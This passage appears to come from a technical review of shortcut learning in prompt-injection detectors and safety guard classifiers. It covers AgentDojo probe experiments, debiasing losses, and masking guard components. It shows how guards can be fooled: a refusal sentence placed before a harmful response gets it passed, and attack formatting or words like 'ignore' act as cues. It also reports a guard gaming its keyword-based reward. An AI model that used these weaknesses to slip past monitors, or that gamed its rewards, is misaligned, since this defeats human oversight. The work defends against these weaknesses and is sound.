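| New classifier, standard data | 0.92 | 59 | 95 | 97 |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17 | 11 | 96 |

The new classifier accounts for about a third of the drop in flagged twins and almost none of the drop in flagged look-alikes, and the data accounts for the rest. All three versions had a median AUROC near 1.00 in the standard evaluation, so a developer who used only that test would have seen no reason to prefer the repaired probe.

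Two features of the benchmark may inflate these results. AgentDojo uses the same bank account or email address for every attack within an application, so a probe could learn to recognise it. The test look-alikes also use the same signed block as the training ones, and their notices, though new, come from the same pool of 80 sentences.

### Which addition removes which cue

In an ablation, Kale and Vishwanath retrained the new classifier with different additions to the standard data, always using the same layer of each model. The table again gives medians in seen applications, with the percentages flagged at the default threshold.

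| Training data | AUROC against twins | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 0.94 | 57 | 96 | 85 | 96 |
| + clean moments from other positions | 0.97 | 45 | 94 | 80 | 97 |
| + twins | 0.99 | 22 | 89 | 50 | 95 |
| + look-alikes | 0.94 | 37 | 12 | 42 | 94 |
| + plain-text attacks | 0.94 | 64 | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| + twins and look-alikes | 0.98 | 16 | 9 | 26 | 92 |
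| + all additions | 0.98 | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |

Adding twins to the training data cut the share of twins that the probe flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding look-alikes instead cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 96% to 12%, but it still flagged 37% of twins. When both were added, the probe flagged few twins or look-alikes.

These results are strong evidence that each addition removes its own cue. Twins occur at the same moments as the attacks, so they stop position from predicting the label, but they contain no signed block and teach the probe nothing about that formatting. Look-alikes teach the probe that the block can be harmless. If any extra negatives would have worked, the two additions should have had similar effects on both error rates. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions still left 45% of twins flagged,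 so clean text in general is not enough. The probe caught at least 92% of plain-text attacks in every version, so it was not just flagging less of everything.

Adding look-alikes reduced the share of flagged twins by 20 points. Look-alikes also occur at the same positions as attacks, so they may have had some effect on the position cue. But the AUROC against twins stayed at 0.94, whereas adding twins raised it to 0.99. Much of the 20-point drop therefore probably came from lower scores overall, with little improvement in telling attacks from twins.

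In the invented dataset with two cues, repairing one cue made the other a better predictor of the label. No similar effect appears here, since adding twins slightly lowered the share of look-alikes that were flagged. But that share started at 96%, so it had little room to rise.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found a similar effect in probes that predict whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user prompts classified 94.5% of the user prompts as tests after a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose lowered this to 7.2%. This evidence is weaker than the AgentDojo ablation. Each combination came from its own source or rewriting process, and the training and test prompts shared those sources, so the retrained probe may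 have learned to recognise the four sources.

### Harmless instructions and unfamiliar formatting

None of the probes were trained on harmless instructions, so these instructions test whether the repair also helps with a kind of text it did not include. In applications seen in training, the standard probe flagged 90% of the harmless instructions at the default threshold, and the repaired probe flagged 33%. In the ablation, twins and look-alikes each lowered this rate. Adding plain-text attacks to both raised it from 26% to 33%, perhaps because these attacks are also bare instructions.

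A deployed filter would use a stricter threshold. At a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, the repaired probe flagged 12% of harmless instructions and the standard probe flagged 14%, so most of the repaired probe's advantage disappears. The new classifier trained on standard data flagged 24%. The improvement on look-alikes holds up better, with the repaired probe flagging 2% of them and the standard probe 22%.

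Kale and Vishwanath also put harmless notices into two other attack templates, one that begins with "TODO:" and one with a fake system-message heading. Training had included these templates only in attacks. The new classifier flagged 92% of these notices after training on standard data and 49% after training on matched negatives, compared with 11% for notices in the signed block. Some of the improvement thus extended to templates that had appeared only in attacks, whereas in PIDS-Bench, DeBERTa's false positives on external prompts hardly changed. The obvious next step would be to add harmless look-alikes in every template to the training data.

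### New applications and the choice of threshold

In a harder test, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two, for all six possible pairs. The repaired probe still flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe. But at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

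Much of this loss comes from the threshold. The repaired probe scores everything lower in an unfamiliar application, so fewer inputs reach 0.5. But it ranks plain-text attacks above clean twins slightly better than the standard probe does (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). The standard probe's 95% is also less impressive because it flags most twins too. In the ablation, much of the drop in scores came from the look-alikes, which on their own reduced the share of plain-text attacks flagged from 87% to 60%.

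For the same reason, the low false alarm rate in new applications is less impressive. The new classifier's AUROC for separating real attacks from twins was 0.91 when trained on standard data and 0.92 when trained with matched negatives. It rose clearly for two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, and hardly changed or fell slightly for the other four. Most of the reduction in flagged twins therefore seems to come from lower scores overall. Training on three applications instead of two did not help.

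To estimate the practical effect, Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that the second check catches every attack it receives. They compared the default threshold with one that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications and one that flags 1% in the test application. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks (those the agent fell for) that were flagged. Numbers in brackets are thousands of second checks per million tool outputs.

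| Applications and threshold | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, default | 100 (315) | 100 (211) | 99 (74) |
| Seen, from training applications | 79 (20) | 91 (45) | 95 (21) |
| Seen, from test application | 86 (18) | 86 (23) | 94 (31) |
| New, default | 100 (290) | 99 (144) | 88 (41) |
| New, from training applications | 80 (60) | 69 (42) | 82 (37) |
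| New, from test application | 87 (23) | 82 (26) | 74 (21) |

At one second per check, the standard probe at its default threshold would require about 88 hours of checking per million outputs in seen applications, compared with about 21 hours for the repaired probe. Stricter thresholds remove most of this difference because most clean twins score below them and most successful attacks still score above them. With a threshold set from a new application's own traffic, the standard probe stops more attacks than the repaired one (87% against 74%) for a similar amount of checking.

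With the threshold from the training applications, the repaired probe stops 95% of successful attacks in seen applications, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of that gain comes from the new classifier, which reaches 91% without the added data. The samples are also small, with 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, and the gain from the added data alone was clearly above zero for only one of the six models. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that matched negatives reduce false alarms than that they help catch more attacks.

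Assuming a perfect second check is optimistic. Liu gave two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool output. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught only 57% and 55% of AgentDojo attacks. Liu also found that detectors' false positive rates carry over to new settings better than their detection rates do. The rank correlation between AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67 when detectors were ranked by false positives, compared with 0.28 when they were ranked by attacks caught.

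### A filter that reads only text

Kale and Vishwanath repeated the experiment with a text classifier, a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. It has no access to the conversation's position or the agent's hidden states. In seen applications, adding matched negatives reduced the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%, and the share of twins from 51% to 8%. The classifier still caught 85% of plain-text attacks, down from 92%. Matched negatives can therefore also help a guard that reads text.

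The text classifier probably flagged so many twins at first because AgentDojo puts its injections in the same files and messages each time, so the ordinary words around an injection become a cue for the attack label. In new applications, where those words are different, the classifier flagged no twins even without the repair.

The text classifier, which counts words, flagged no plain-text attacks in new applications at the default threshold. With a threshold set on the new application's traffic, it stopped 99% of successful attacks after training on standard data and 87% after training on matched negatives, compared with 74% for the repaired probe. Counting words works this well partly because the attacks repeat their wording in every application. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the benchmark's attacks as relatively simple. The repaired probe was better at ranking plain-text attacks above clean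 twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the text classifier. With a threshold set on the training applications, the probe stopped 82% of successful attacks and the text classifier stopped 38%.

Kale and Vishwanath did not retrain a released guard, and a word counter is a weak substitute for one. Some guards also have few false alarms to remove. In Liu's test, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the benign AgentDojo outputs, and it caught 60.9% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. But that test had no look-alikes, so it doesn't show whether the guard relies on the formatting of the attacks.

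## Experiments that change the training objective or edit the trained guard

A developer can also change the loss function instead of the training examples, or correct a trained guard without retraining it. Most of the loss functions date from 2014 to 2021 and come from work on small text and image classifiers, while the methods for correcting trained guards date from 2025 and 2026.

### Product of experts

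Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a method with two stages. The developer first trains a cue-only model, a simple classifier that sees nothing except the suspected cue, and freezes it. The developer then trains the main model, here the guard, as half of a pair. For each label c, the pair's probability is

p_pair(c) ∝ p_guard(c) · p_cue(c),

and the loss is −ln p_pair(correct label). Training updates only the guard. Afterwards the developer discards the cue-only model and uses the guard alone.

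With two labels, multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the log odds. If m is the guard's log odds that a prompt is harmful and b is the cue-only model's, their combined probability that the prompt is harmful is q = 1/(1 + e^(−(m + b))). The gradient of the loss with respect to m is q − y, where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary training.

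In the invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, a trigger word occurs in 450 of the 500 harmful prompts and 50 of the 500 benign ones. The cue-only model therefore gives a prompt with the word a 90% chance of being harmful (b = 2.20). Suppose the guard starts at 50% for every prompt (m = 0). For a harmful prompt with the word, ordinary training has a loss of 0.69 and a gradient of −0.5. When the guard is combined with the cue-only model, q is already 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 and the gradient is −0.1. The table shows the sum of the gradients over all the prompts that contain the word.

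| Prompts with the trigger word | Gradient per prompt, ordinary | Gradient per prompt, pair | Total, ordinary | Total, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (450) | −0.5 | −0.1 | −225 | −45 |
| Benign (50) | +0.5 | +0.9 | +25 | +45 |
| All (500) | | | −200 | 0 |

A negative total raises the guard's score for prompts that contain the word, so ordinary training starts by teaching the guard to treat the word as evidence of harm. In the pair, the few benign prompts with the word cancel out the many harmful ones.

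Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, then

p(c | text) ∝ p(c | rest) · p(c | cue) / p(c).

The cue-only model supplies p(c | cue), and p(c) makes no difference when the classes are equally common. The guard then fits the data best by learning p(c | rest).

However, "the rest" includes every other cue. In the invented dataset, the imperative form also matches the label 90% of the time, and the guard learns it as strongly as it would in ordinary training. If the word and the sentence form were the only features, the repaired guard would flag every command.

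### Learned-mixin and other variants

The independence assumption often fails. For example, the word "ignore" might predict attacks in one source dataset but not in another. A guard that can recognise the source could then predict when the cue-only model will be wrong.

Clark and colleagues built a case like this for the three-label task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They added a token at the start of the second sentence that usually indicated the correct label, and a token at the end that marked whether the first was informative or random. The cue-only model saw only the first token. When that token was random, the main model learned to subtract the cue-only model's prediction from its own. It assigned a probability of 22.5% to the label the first token indicated, while an unbiased model would assign about 33%.

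Learned-mixin corrects this by letting the main model decide how far to trust the cue on each input:

p_pair(c) ∝ p_guard(c) · p_cue(c)^g(x), with g(x) ≥ 0.

In the same experiment, g was about 1.91 when the token was informative and 0.00 when it was random, and the probability rose to 34.5%. But the main model can also learn the cue itself and set g to zero everywhere, which undoes the repair. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes the cue's share of the prediction away from uniform. They tuned its strength on the test set, so results for that version are somewhat optimistic. Their largest gains were 12 points on picture questions whose typical answers differed from those in training, and 9 points on a reading test with distracting sentences.

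A simpler approach weights each example by 1 − p_cue(correct label). In the invented dataset, a harmful prompt with the trigger word would get a weight of 0.1 and a benign one 0.9. The debiased focal loss raises this weight to a power γ, so with γ = 2 the two weights would be 0.01 and 0.81. Weighting fails when the cue is about equally helpful on every example. In one test, the added token ruled out one of the three labels, so the cue-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. The weights were nearly equal and the main model still learned the cue, whereas the product of experts worked.

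WildGuard's training data would be an unusual case for these methods because every refusal of a harmful prompt in it is labeled "unharmful". A cue-only model would be almost certain about those examples, so they would contribute almost nothing to the guard's training, and the guard could not learn the refusal shortcut from them. But the data would still contain no harmful response that includes a refusal, and the guard would keep any association between refusals and harmlessness that its base model already had.

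*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the cue-only model with a weak model trained on the full task. The weak model learns the shortcuts itself, so the developer doesn't have to name a cue. As with adversarial filtering, the guard may then learn less from plainly harmful requests, because the weak model also gets those right.

### Group DRO

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define one group for each combination of cue and label and minimise

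max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(x_i, y_i),

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g and ℓ is the ordinary loss. In the invented dataset, only 50 of the 1,000 prompts are benign and contain the trigger word. A guard that gets all of them wrong has an error rate of only 5% from this group under the average loss. Under group DRO the group's error rate counts as 100%, and training concentrates on it until another group becomes the worst.

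Group DRO does little if the model can fit every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on a sentence-pair task in which negation words often accompany contradictions. After training to convergence, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with the ordinary loss and 66.4% with group DRO. When they stopped training early, it was 66.0% with the ordinary loss and 77.7% with group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights also worked on two image datasets, but it did not help on the sentence-pair task. Guards built on large language models can probably fit most of their training data too, so a developer would have to control the length of training.

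Group DRO also needs examples in every group. WildGuard's data has no harmful responses that contain a refusal, so group DRO can't compute a loss for that group. GuardReasoner's data has 114, which might be enough, since Sagawa and colleagues' smallest group had 56 examples.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example for a cue is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid it by using a model's own early mistakes:

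1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but only for a small number of passes through the data. It tends to learn the easy correlations first.
2. Collect the set E of training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a new model in which each example in E counts λ times and every other example counts once.

Suppose the early model in the invented dataset flags only the prompts that contain the trigger word, and flags all of them. It gets 100 prompts wrong, 50 harmful ones without the word and 50 benign ones with it. With λ = 9, these errors count as 900 prompts, equal to the 900 it got right, so the word no longer predicts the label. The imperative form still matches the label 90% of the time, because it is as common in the errors as in the rest of each class. As the experiments on cars and backgrounds showed, a method that starts from early mistakes finds only the cue that the early model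 used.

The early model's mistakes are a rough guide even to that cue. In CivilComments, the toxicity dataset from the UNMASK audit, the set E contained 96.9% of the training examples from the group on which ordinary training did worst, but those examples made up only 7.8% of E. Some of the other examples in E could be mislabelled. Guard data contain many label errors, and *Just Train Twice* would count each mislabelled example in E λ times.

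The method also needs some labels for the cue. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first training run and the value of λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of bird images fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of only 119 labelled examples was enough on that dataset.

### Results on CivilComments

CivilComments is the closest of the standard tests to guard data. Its shortcut is the link between identity terms and the toxic label. In this version of the dataset, from the *WILDS* benchmark (2020), the training and test comments come from different articles. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy across 16 groups, each containing either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities.

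Liu and colleagues compared five ways of training a classifier on these comments. CVaR DRO focuses training on the examples that currently have the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased model has a high loss. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Cue labels in training | Average | Worst group |
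|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | no | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 92.5 | 58.8 |
| *Just Train Twice* | no | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.9 | 69.9 |

*Just Train Twice* came within a point of group DRO without labels for the identities in the training comments, and it lost less average accuracy. Group DRO was at a disadvantage, though, because it cannot handle overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues had to train it with four groups, defined by a comment's label and whether the comment mentioned any of the identities.

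These gains probably don't come mainly from removing the identity shortcut. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO. Balancing the labels ignores identity terms but makes a classifier more likely to call a comment toxic, which can by itself raise worst-group accuracy at a single threshold. Testing the classifiers on comments with the identity terms replaced would show whether they had become less sensitive to those terms.

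### Domain-adversarial training

The methods above reduce what a guard learns from a cue, while domain-adversarial training is meant to remove information from the guard's internal representation. The model has a shared part that turns text into features and two classifiers that use those features. One classifier predicts the label, and the other predicts the text's domain, which for a guard could be the source dataset.

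*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) inserts a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. The shared part therefore receives the gradient

∂L_label/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ.

The domain classifier learns to recognise the source, while the shared part learns features that make the source harder to recognise. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as features that predict the label but do not depend on the domain.

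This method suits a guard only if each source contains both labels, and 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's benchmark did not. When a source has only one label, any feature that separates attacks from harmless text also helps to identify the source, so a strong penalty could remove real evidence of an attack. Clark and colleagues give a similar reason for not using adversarial removal on their cues, which the model needed for the task.

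The methods differ in what a developer has to know before training:

| Method | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Product of experts, learned-mixin | The cue, in a form that a simple model can use |
| Product of experts with a weak model | No named cue, but a weak model that learns mostly shortcuts |
| Group DRO | The cue's value for every training example, and examples in every group |
| *Just Train Twice* | The cue's value for a small validation set |
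| Domain-adversarial training | The source of every training example |

### What a debiased model still represents

A model can stop making the errors that a cue causes and still represent the cue internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used product of experts, debiased focal loss and a related method to train BERT on sentence pairs. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states to detect the cue, such as whether all of the second sentence's words appear in the same order in the first.

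Ordinary BERT was right on 6.5% of the HANS pairs in which this cue is misleading, and the best debiased version on 57.6%. The probe detected the cue with 91.3% accuracy in the ordinary model and 95.1% in the debiased one. Mendelson and Belinkov also measured how compactly the probe could encode the answers, which accounts for how hard they are to extract. By this measure too, the cue was easier to extract from all the debiased models than from the ordinary one.

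The debiased models made fewer errors, so this does not mean that they still used the cue in the old way. A model may have to recognise misleading pairs more clearly to treat them differently. But the cue remains available in the hidden states, so a developer who later trained a new final layer on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

### Objectives in recent guards

None of these losses seems to have become a standard part of guard training. Developers have recently changed the objective mostly to raise overall accuracy. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter guard first on ordinary examples, then on hard cases, and finally on preferences between right and wrong outputs. Like *Just Train Twice*, this puts extra emphasis on errors, as does the selection of difficult examples by Sreedhar and colleagues. DT-Guard's average F1 was 0.878, compared with 0.858 for the 8-billion-parameter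 Qwen3Guard. A guard can reach a higher F1 while still relying on the same cues as before.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning on labelled examples taught a guard mainly surface patterns and made it flag more harmless inputs. Its developers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the guard's label and explanation. When part of the reward depended on keywords in the explanation, the guard could score well by labelling a prompt harmful while explaining that it was harmless. When the harmless prompts resembled those used in fine-tuning, the guard earned nearly the maximum reward in training but did worse on harmless test prompts, so the new objective did not compensate for the repeated patterns in the data.

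*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) is the recent method most similar to the older losses, but it trains reasoning models to refuse harmful requests rather than training a guard. It masks individual words to find which ones change the model's decision to refuse, then generates benign prompts that contain those words. It also adds a training term meant to keep the decision the same when only the formatting changes. The same combination could apply to a guard, but its effect there is unknown.

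### A shortcut mitigation method on an injection detector

Li and Liu directly compared their own repair data with an existing shortcut mitigation method, which they describe as regularisation. The method comes from *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). It automatically finds words that a classifier uses as shortcuts and masks them, either during training or when the classifier is in use. Li and Liu do not say which version they applied to their detector.

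| Detector | NotInject prompts passed (%) | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 64.3 | 76.0 |
| With the mitigation method | 86.7 | 65.5 |
| With Li and Liu's repair sentences | 87.3 | 77.4 |

Both repairs removed most of the false positives on NotInject, but the mitigation method also raised the share of missed attacks from 24% to 34%. Li and Liu argue that shortcuts are hard to remove without harming detection because detecting injections depends on patterns as well as meaning. This is plausible, since many real attacks contain the word "ignore", and a detector that cannot use that word as a signal has less evidence for identifying them.

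But the comparison favours the repair sentences because they came from the same generator and prompt as NotInject. Li and Liu also don't report this method's results on other benign prompts or at a fixed false positive rate. Some of the lost detection could come from lower scores on all inputs, which a new threshold might partly correct.

### Subtracting the score of a shuffled prompt

Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. Their method, counterfactual inference, runs the guard twice, once on the prompt X and once on the same words in random order. The shuffled prompt keeps the keywords but loses most of the meaning that depends on word order. They take the guard's score for it as an estimate of the shortcut's effect and subtract part of that score:

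f_corrected(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

In this formula, f is the guard's output before it is converted to a probability, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords associated with a class. Suppose the guard flags positive scores and αλ is 0.5. A harmless prompt full of words associated with harm might score 1.0 in its normal order and 2.4 when shuffled. Its corrected score is 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.2, so the guard lets it through. A harmful prompt that scores 3.0 in its normal order and 2.4 when shuffled has a corrected score of 1.8, so the guard still flags it. But the guard now also lets through a disguised attack with the same two scores as the harmless prompt.

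Tasawong and colleagues corrected for harmful-associated and safe-associated words separately. The table gives WildGuard's average recall and precision on six benchmarks, in percent.

| α | Recall, harmful words corrected | Precision, harmful words corrected | Recall, safe words corrected | Precision, safe words corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6 | 69.2 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| 0.4 | 92.2 | 71.5 | 94.3 | 67.8 |
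| 0.8 | 89.1 | 73.9 | 94.8 | 66.1 |
| 1.0 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 95.0 | 65.1 |

Correcting for words associated with harmful prompts reduced false positives but let more harmful prompts through, while correcting for words associated with safe prompts had the opposite effect and lowered average F1 at every correction strength. The best average F1 was 80.8, compared with 79.6 for the original guard.

Moving the threshold also trades precision against recall, so these figures don't show whether the correction improved the guard's judgement at all. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would settle this. The result is probably weak because shuffling the words preserves some real evidence of harm. The words "bomb", "build" and "undetected" suggest a dangerous request in any order, so the subtraction removes some of that evidence along with the shortcut. Running the guard twice also roughly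 doubles the computation. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction cannot produce an understanding of intent and that developers should address shortcuts during training.

### Masking parts of the guard

Feng and colleagues searched guards for the parts that turn a refusal into an "unharmful" verdict and switched them off. They searched attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons in the layers that process each token separately. For a guard that outputs its verdict directly, the method has four steps.

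1. Find 300 cases in WildGuard's training data in which the guard flags a harmful response but passes it once a refusal sentence stands at the start.
2. Add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses, with the guard's original outputs as the targets.
3. Freeze the guard's weights and learn an on/off gate for every head and neuron. The gates divide the guard into two complementary parts. One has to reproduce the normal outputs from step 2, and the other has to reproduce the mistaken verdicts from step 1.
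4. Set the weights of the part that reproduces the mistakes to zero.

The loss for the gates is

L = 10 · L_normal(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse,

where M is the set of gates for the part that stays, and L_sparse penalises switching off many components. The two GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning first, so for them Feng and colleagues contrasted two refusal sentences in the same response, one that misled the guard and one that did not. Finding the gates takes a few hours on one GPU, and the edited guard costs no more to run than the original.

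The table shows results on WildGuard's test set, in percent, before and after masking. Failures are defined as in the audit, with the refusal at the start of the response. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and F1.

| Guard | Failures | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 → 2.9 | 67.4 → 72.0 | 2.1 → 3.3 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 → 11.7 | 74.1 → 76.6 | 3.0 → 5.0 |
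| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 → 8.5 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 → 0.4 | 64.2 → 77.3 | 5.6 → 11.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 → 0.4 | 62.4 → 77.3 | 2.6 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 → 0.4 | 76.6 → 73.4 | 4.8 → 5.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 → 0.0 | 81.2 → 82.3 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

After masking, refusals caused failures in 3.4% of cases on average, down from 16.4%. This is close to the 4.2% average that sentences expressing no refusal caused before masking. Average F1 on unedited responses barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%.

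F1 stayed stable, but the guards shifted towards flagging more. Across the seven guards, the false positive rate rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, and it more than doubled for both Llama Guard models. A guard that flags more of everything will also have fewer failures, so part of the Llama Guard models' improvement may be unrelated to refusals. Increased flagging cannot explain the results for Qwen3Guard 8B and GuardReasoner 8B, whose false positive rates hardly changed. For WildGuard, the increase of about one percentage point seems far too small to account for a 35-point drop in failures.

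The effect also carried over to refusal positions and datasets beyond those used to learn the gates. Feng and colleagues learned the gates only from refusals at the start of a response, yet average failures for refusals at the end fell from 12.2% to 2.8%, so the same components seem to be involved wherever the refusal appears. For refusals at the start, failures fell from 20.4% to 4.1% on the Aegis 2.0 test set and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, which has its own harm categories. Average F1 rose by about 2.5 points on both datasets.

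The share of components masked ranged from 0.7% in Qwen3Guard 8B to 8.6% in WildGuard, which is a large part of a guard to delete. In WildGuard, masking only heads left failures at 16.0%, while masking only neurons brought them to zero. But masking only neurons also cut recall to 30.1% and F1 to 41.6%, so the guard had few correct verdicts that could turn wrong. Feng and colleagues did not report results for masking the same number of random components, which would show how much of the change comes from general damage to the guard.

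### Separating a cue from its legitimate use

Refusal language is a shortcut for judging harm, but a guard such as WildGuard also has to report whether a response is a refusal, which it could not do if it lost all sensitivity to refusals. Feng and colleagues tested the five guards that report refusals. The guards' average F1 for recognising refusals fell from 87.1% to 86.6%, and the share of genuine refusals they recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. The share of harmful responses that an inserted sentence could make them label as refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.7%.

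The guards could thus still recognise refusals after masking had weakened a refusal's effect on the harm verdict. This fits Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that a debiased model can represent a cue clearly while making fewer of the errors that the cue causes. A repair has to change how much the cue affects a particular verdict, but it does not have to remove the cue from the model, which is what domain-adversarial training tries to do.

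Refusals may be an easy case because they are legitimate evidence mostly for a different output from the one they distort. In an injection detector, the word "ignore" is legitimate evidence for the same verdict it distorts. It should count when it tells an AI agent to drop its instructions, but not when it refers to a compiler warning. Deleting the components that respond to the word would probably lower the detection rate somewhat, as masking shortcut words may have done in Li and Liu's comparison. Handling such a word correctly requires a guard that makes better use of context, and neither deletion nor subtraction adds that ability.

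Feng and colleagues tested only one family of cue. They measured failures in the masked guards with the same three refusal sentences they had used to find the gates, so their results show transfer to new positions and datasets but not to new wording. The unmasked WildGuard's failure rate varied widely with wording. "I cannot" alone caused failures in 4.6% of harmful responses, a full refusal in 21.4%, and the same refusal with an apology in 37.7%. Three other refusal sentences gave rates between 7.1% and 37.7%, but Feng and colleagues did not report results for those sentences on the masked guards.

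They also did not test whether masking changed the guards' reliance on keywords, length or format. A simple test for keywords would be to add words associated with safe prompts to harmful ones, as Tasawong and colleagues did, and compare the guards' performance before and after masking.

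## Tests on whole datasets the guard never saw

Testing on a whole dataset from an unfamiliar source can expose reliance on cues that nobody thought to edit. Fomin ran such tests on linear probes, tried seven ways to improve the results, and looked for features that might explain them.

### Source and label in a pooled benchmark

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the tester trains a classifier on all the datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Cross-validation instead splits the pooled examples at random, so each classifier trains on other examples from every dataset it is tested on.

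Fomin's benchmark has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged one very small dataset into another with the same system prompt, which left 17 for the tests. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, and together these 11 make up 61% of the examples.

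In these 11 datasets, a prompt's source usually reveals its label. Every prompt in Mosscap, the main collection of password attacks, comes with the same system prompt about keeping the word "LIGHTHOUSE" secret, while every prompt in the Enron dataset is a harmless company email. A classifier could separate the two perfectly either by recognising attempts to steal a password or by recognising that system prompt and the layout of an email. Across the whole benchmark, a rule that gave each prompt its source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time, but it would be useless on a new source.

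Hidden states contain enough information for such a rule. A logistic regression on those of Llama-3.1-8B named the correct source for 89.1% of prompts.

### The drop on unfamiliar datasets

Fomin trained probes on four language models, reading the hidden state at the last token of the user's message. The table gives their AUROC.

| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
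| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the figures in the last row differ by 16.9. The drop depends heavily on the dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one injection dataset, jayavibhav, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, SafeGuard. The drop also depends on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in the responses of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

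Apart from shortcuts, the gap could also come from the way the scores were pooled. AUROC requires examples of both labels, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 classifiers. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so these scores are not on the same scale. An attack scored by one classifier can therefore rank below a benign prompt scored by another, even if each classifier ranks its own test set well. Pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because some classifiers also ranked prompts badly within a single dataset, with an AUROC of only 0.655 on BIPIA.

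Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole type of attack from training. To measure this effect, Fomin left out entire attack categories. For direct harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the category left out, so training on a similar dataset had helped a lot. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the difference was one percentage point or less. Training on one injection dataset therefore did little to help the probes on another, as we would expect if they relied on source-specific cues.

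Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels. Fomin concludes that single-label datasets do not drive the gap, but this does not follow, because the classifiers still trained on those datasets and could have learned shortcuts from them. Retraining only on datasets with both labels would be a better test. The 12.5 points also seem to come from a different probe, because adding BIPIA raises the figure to 41.1 points, more than the main probe's accuracy on any of the six datasets allows.

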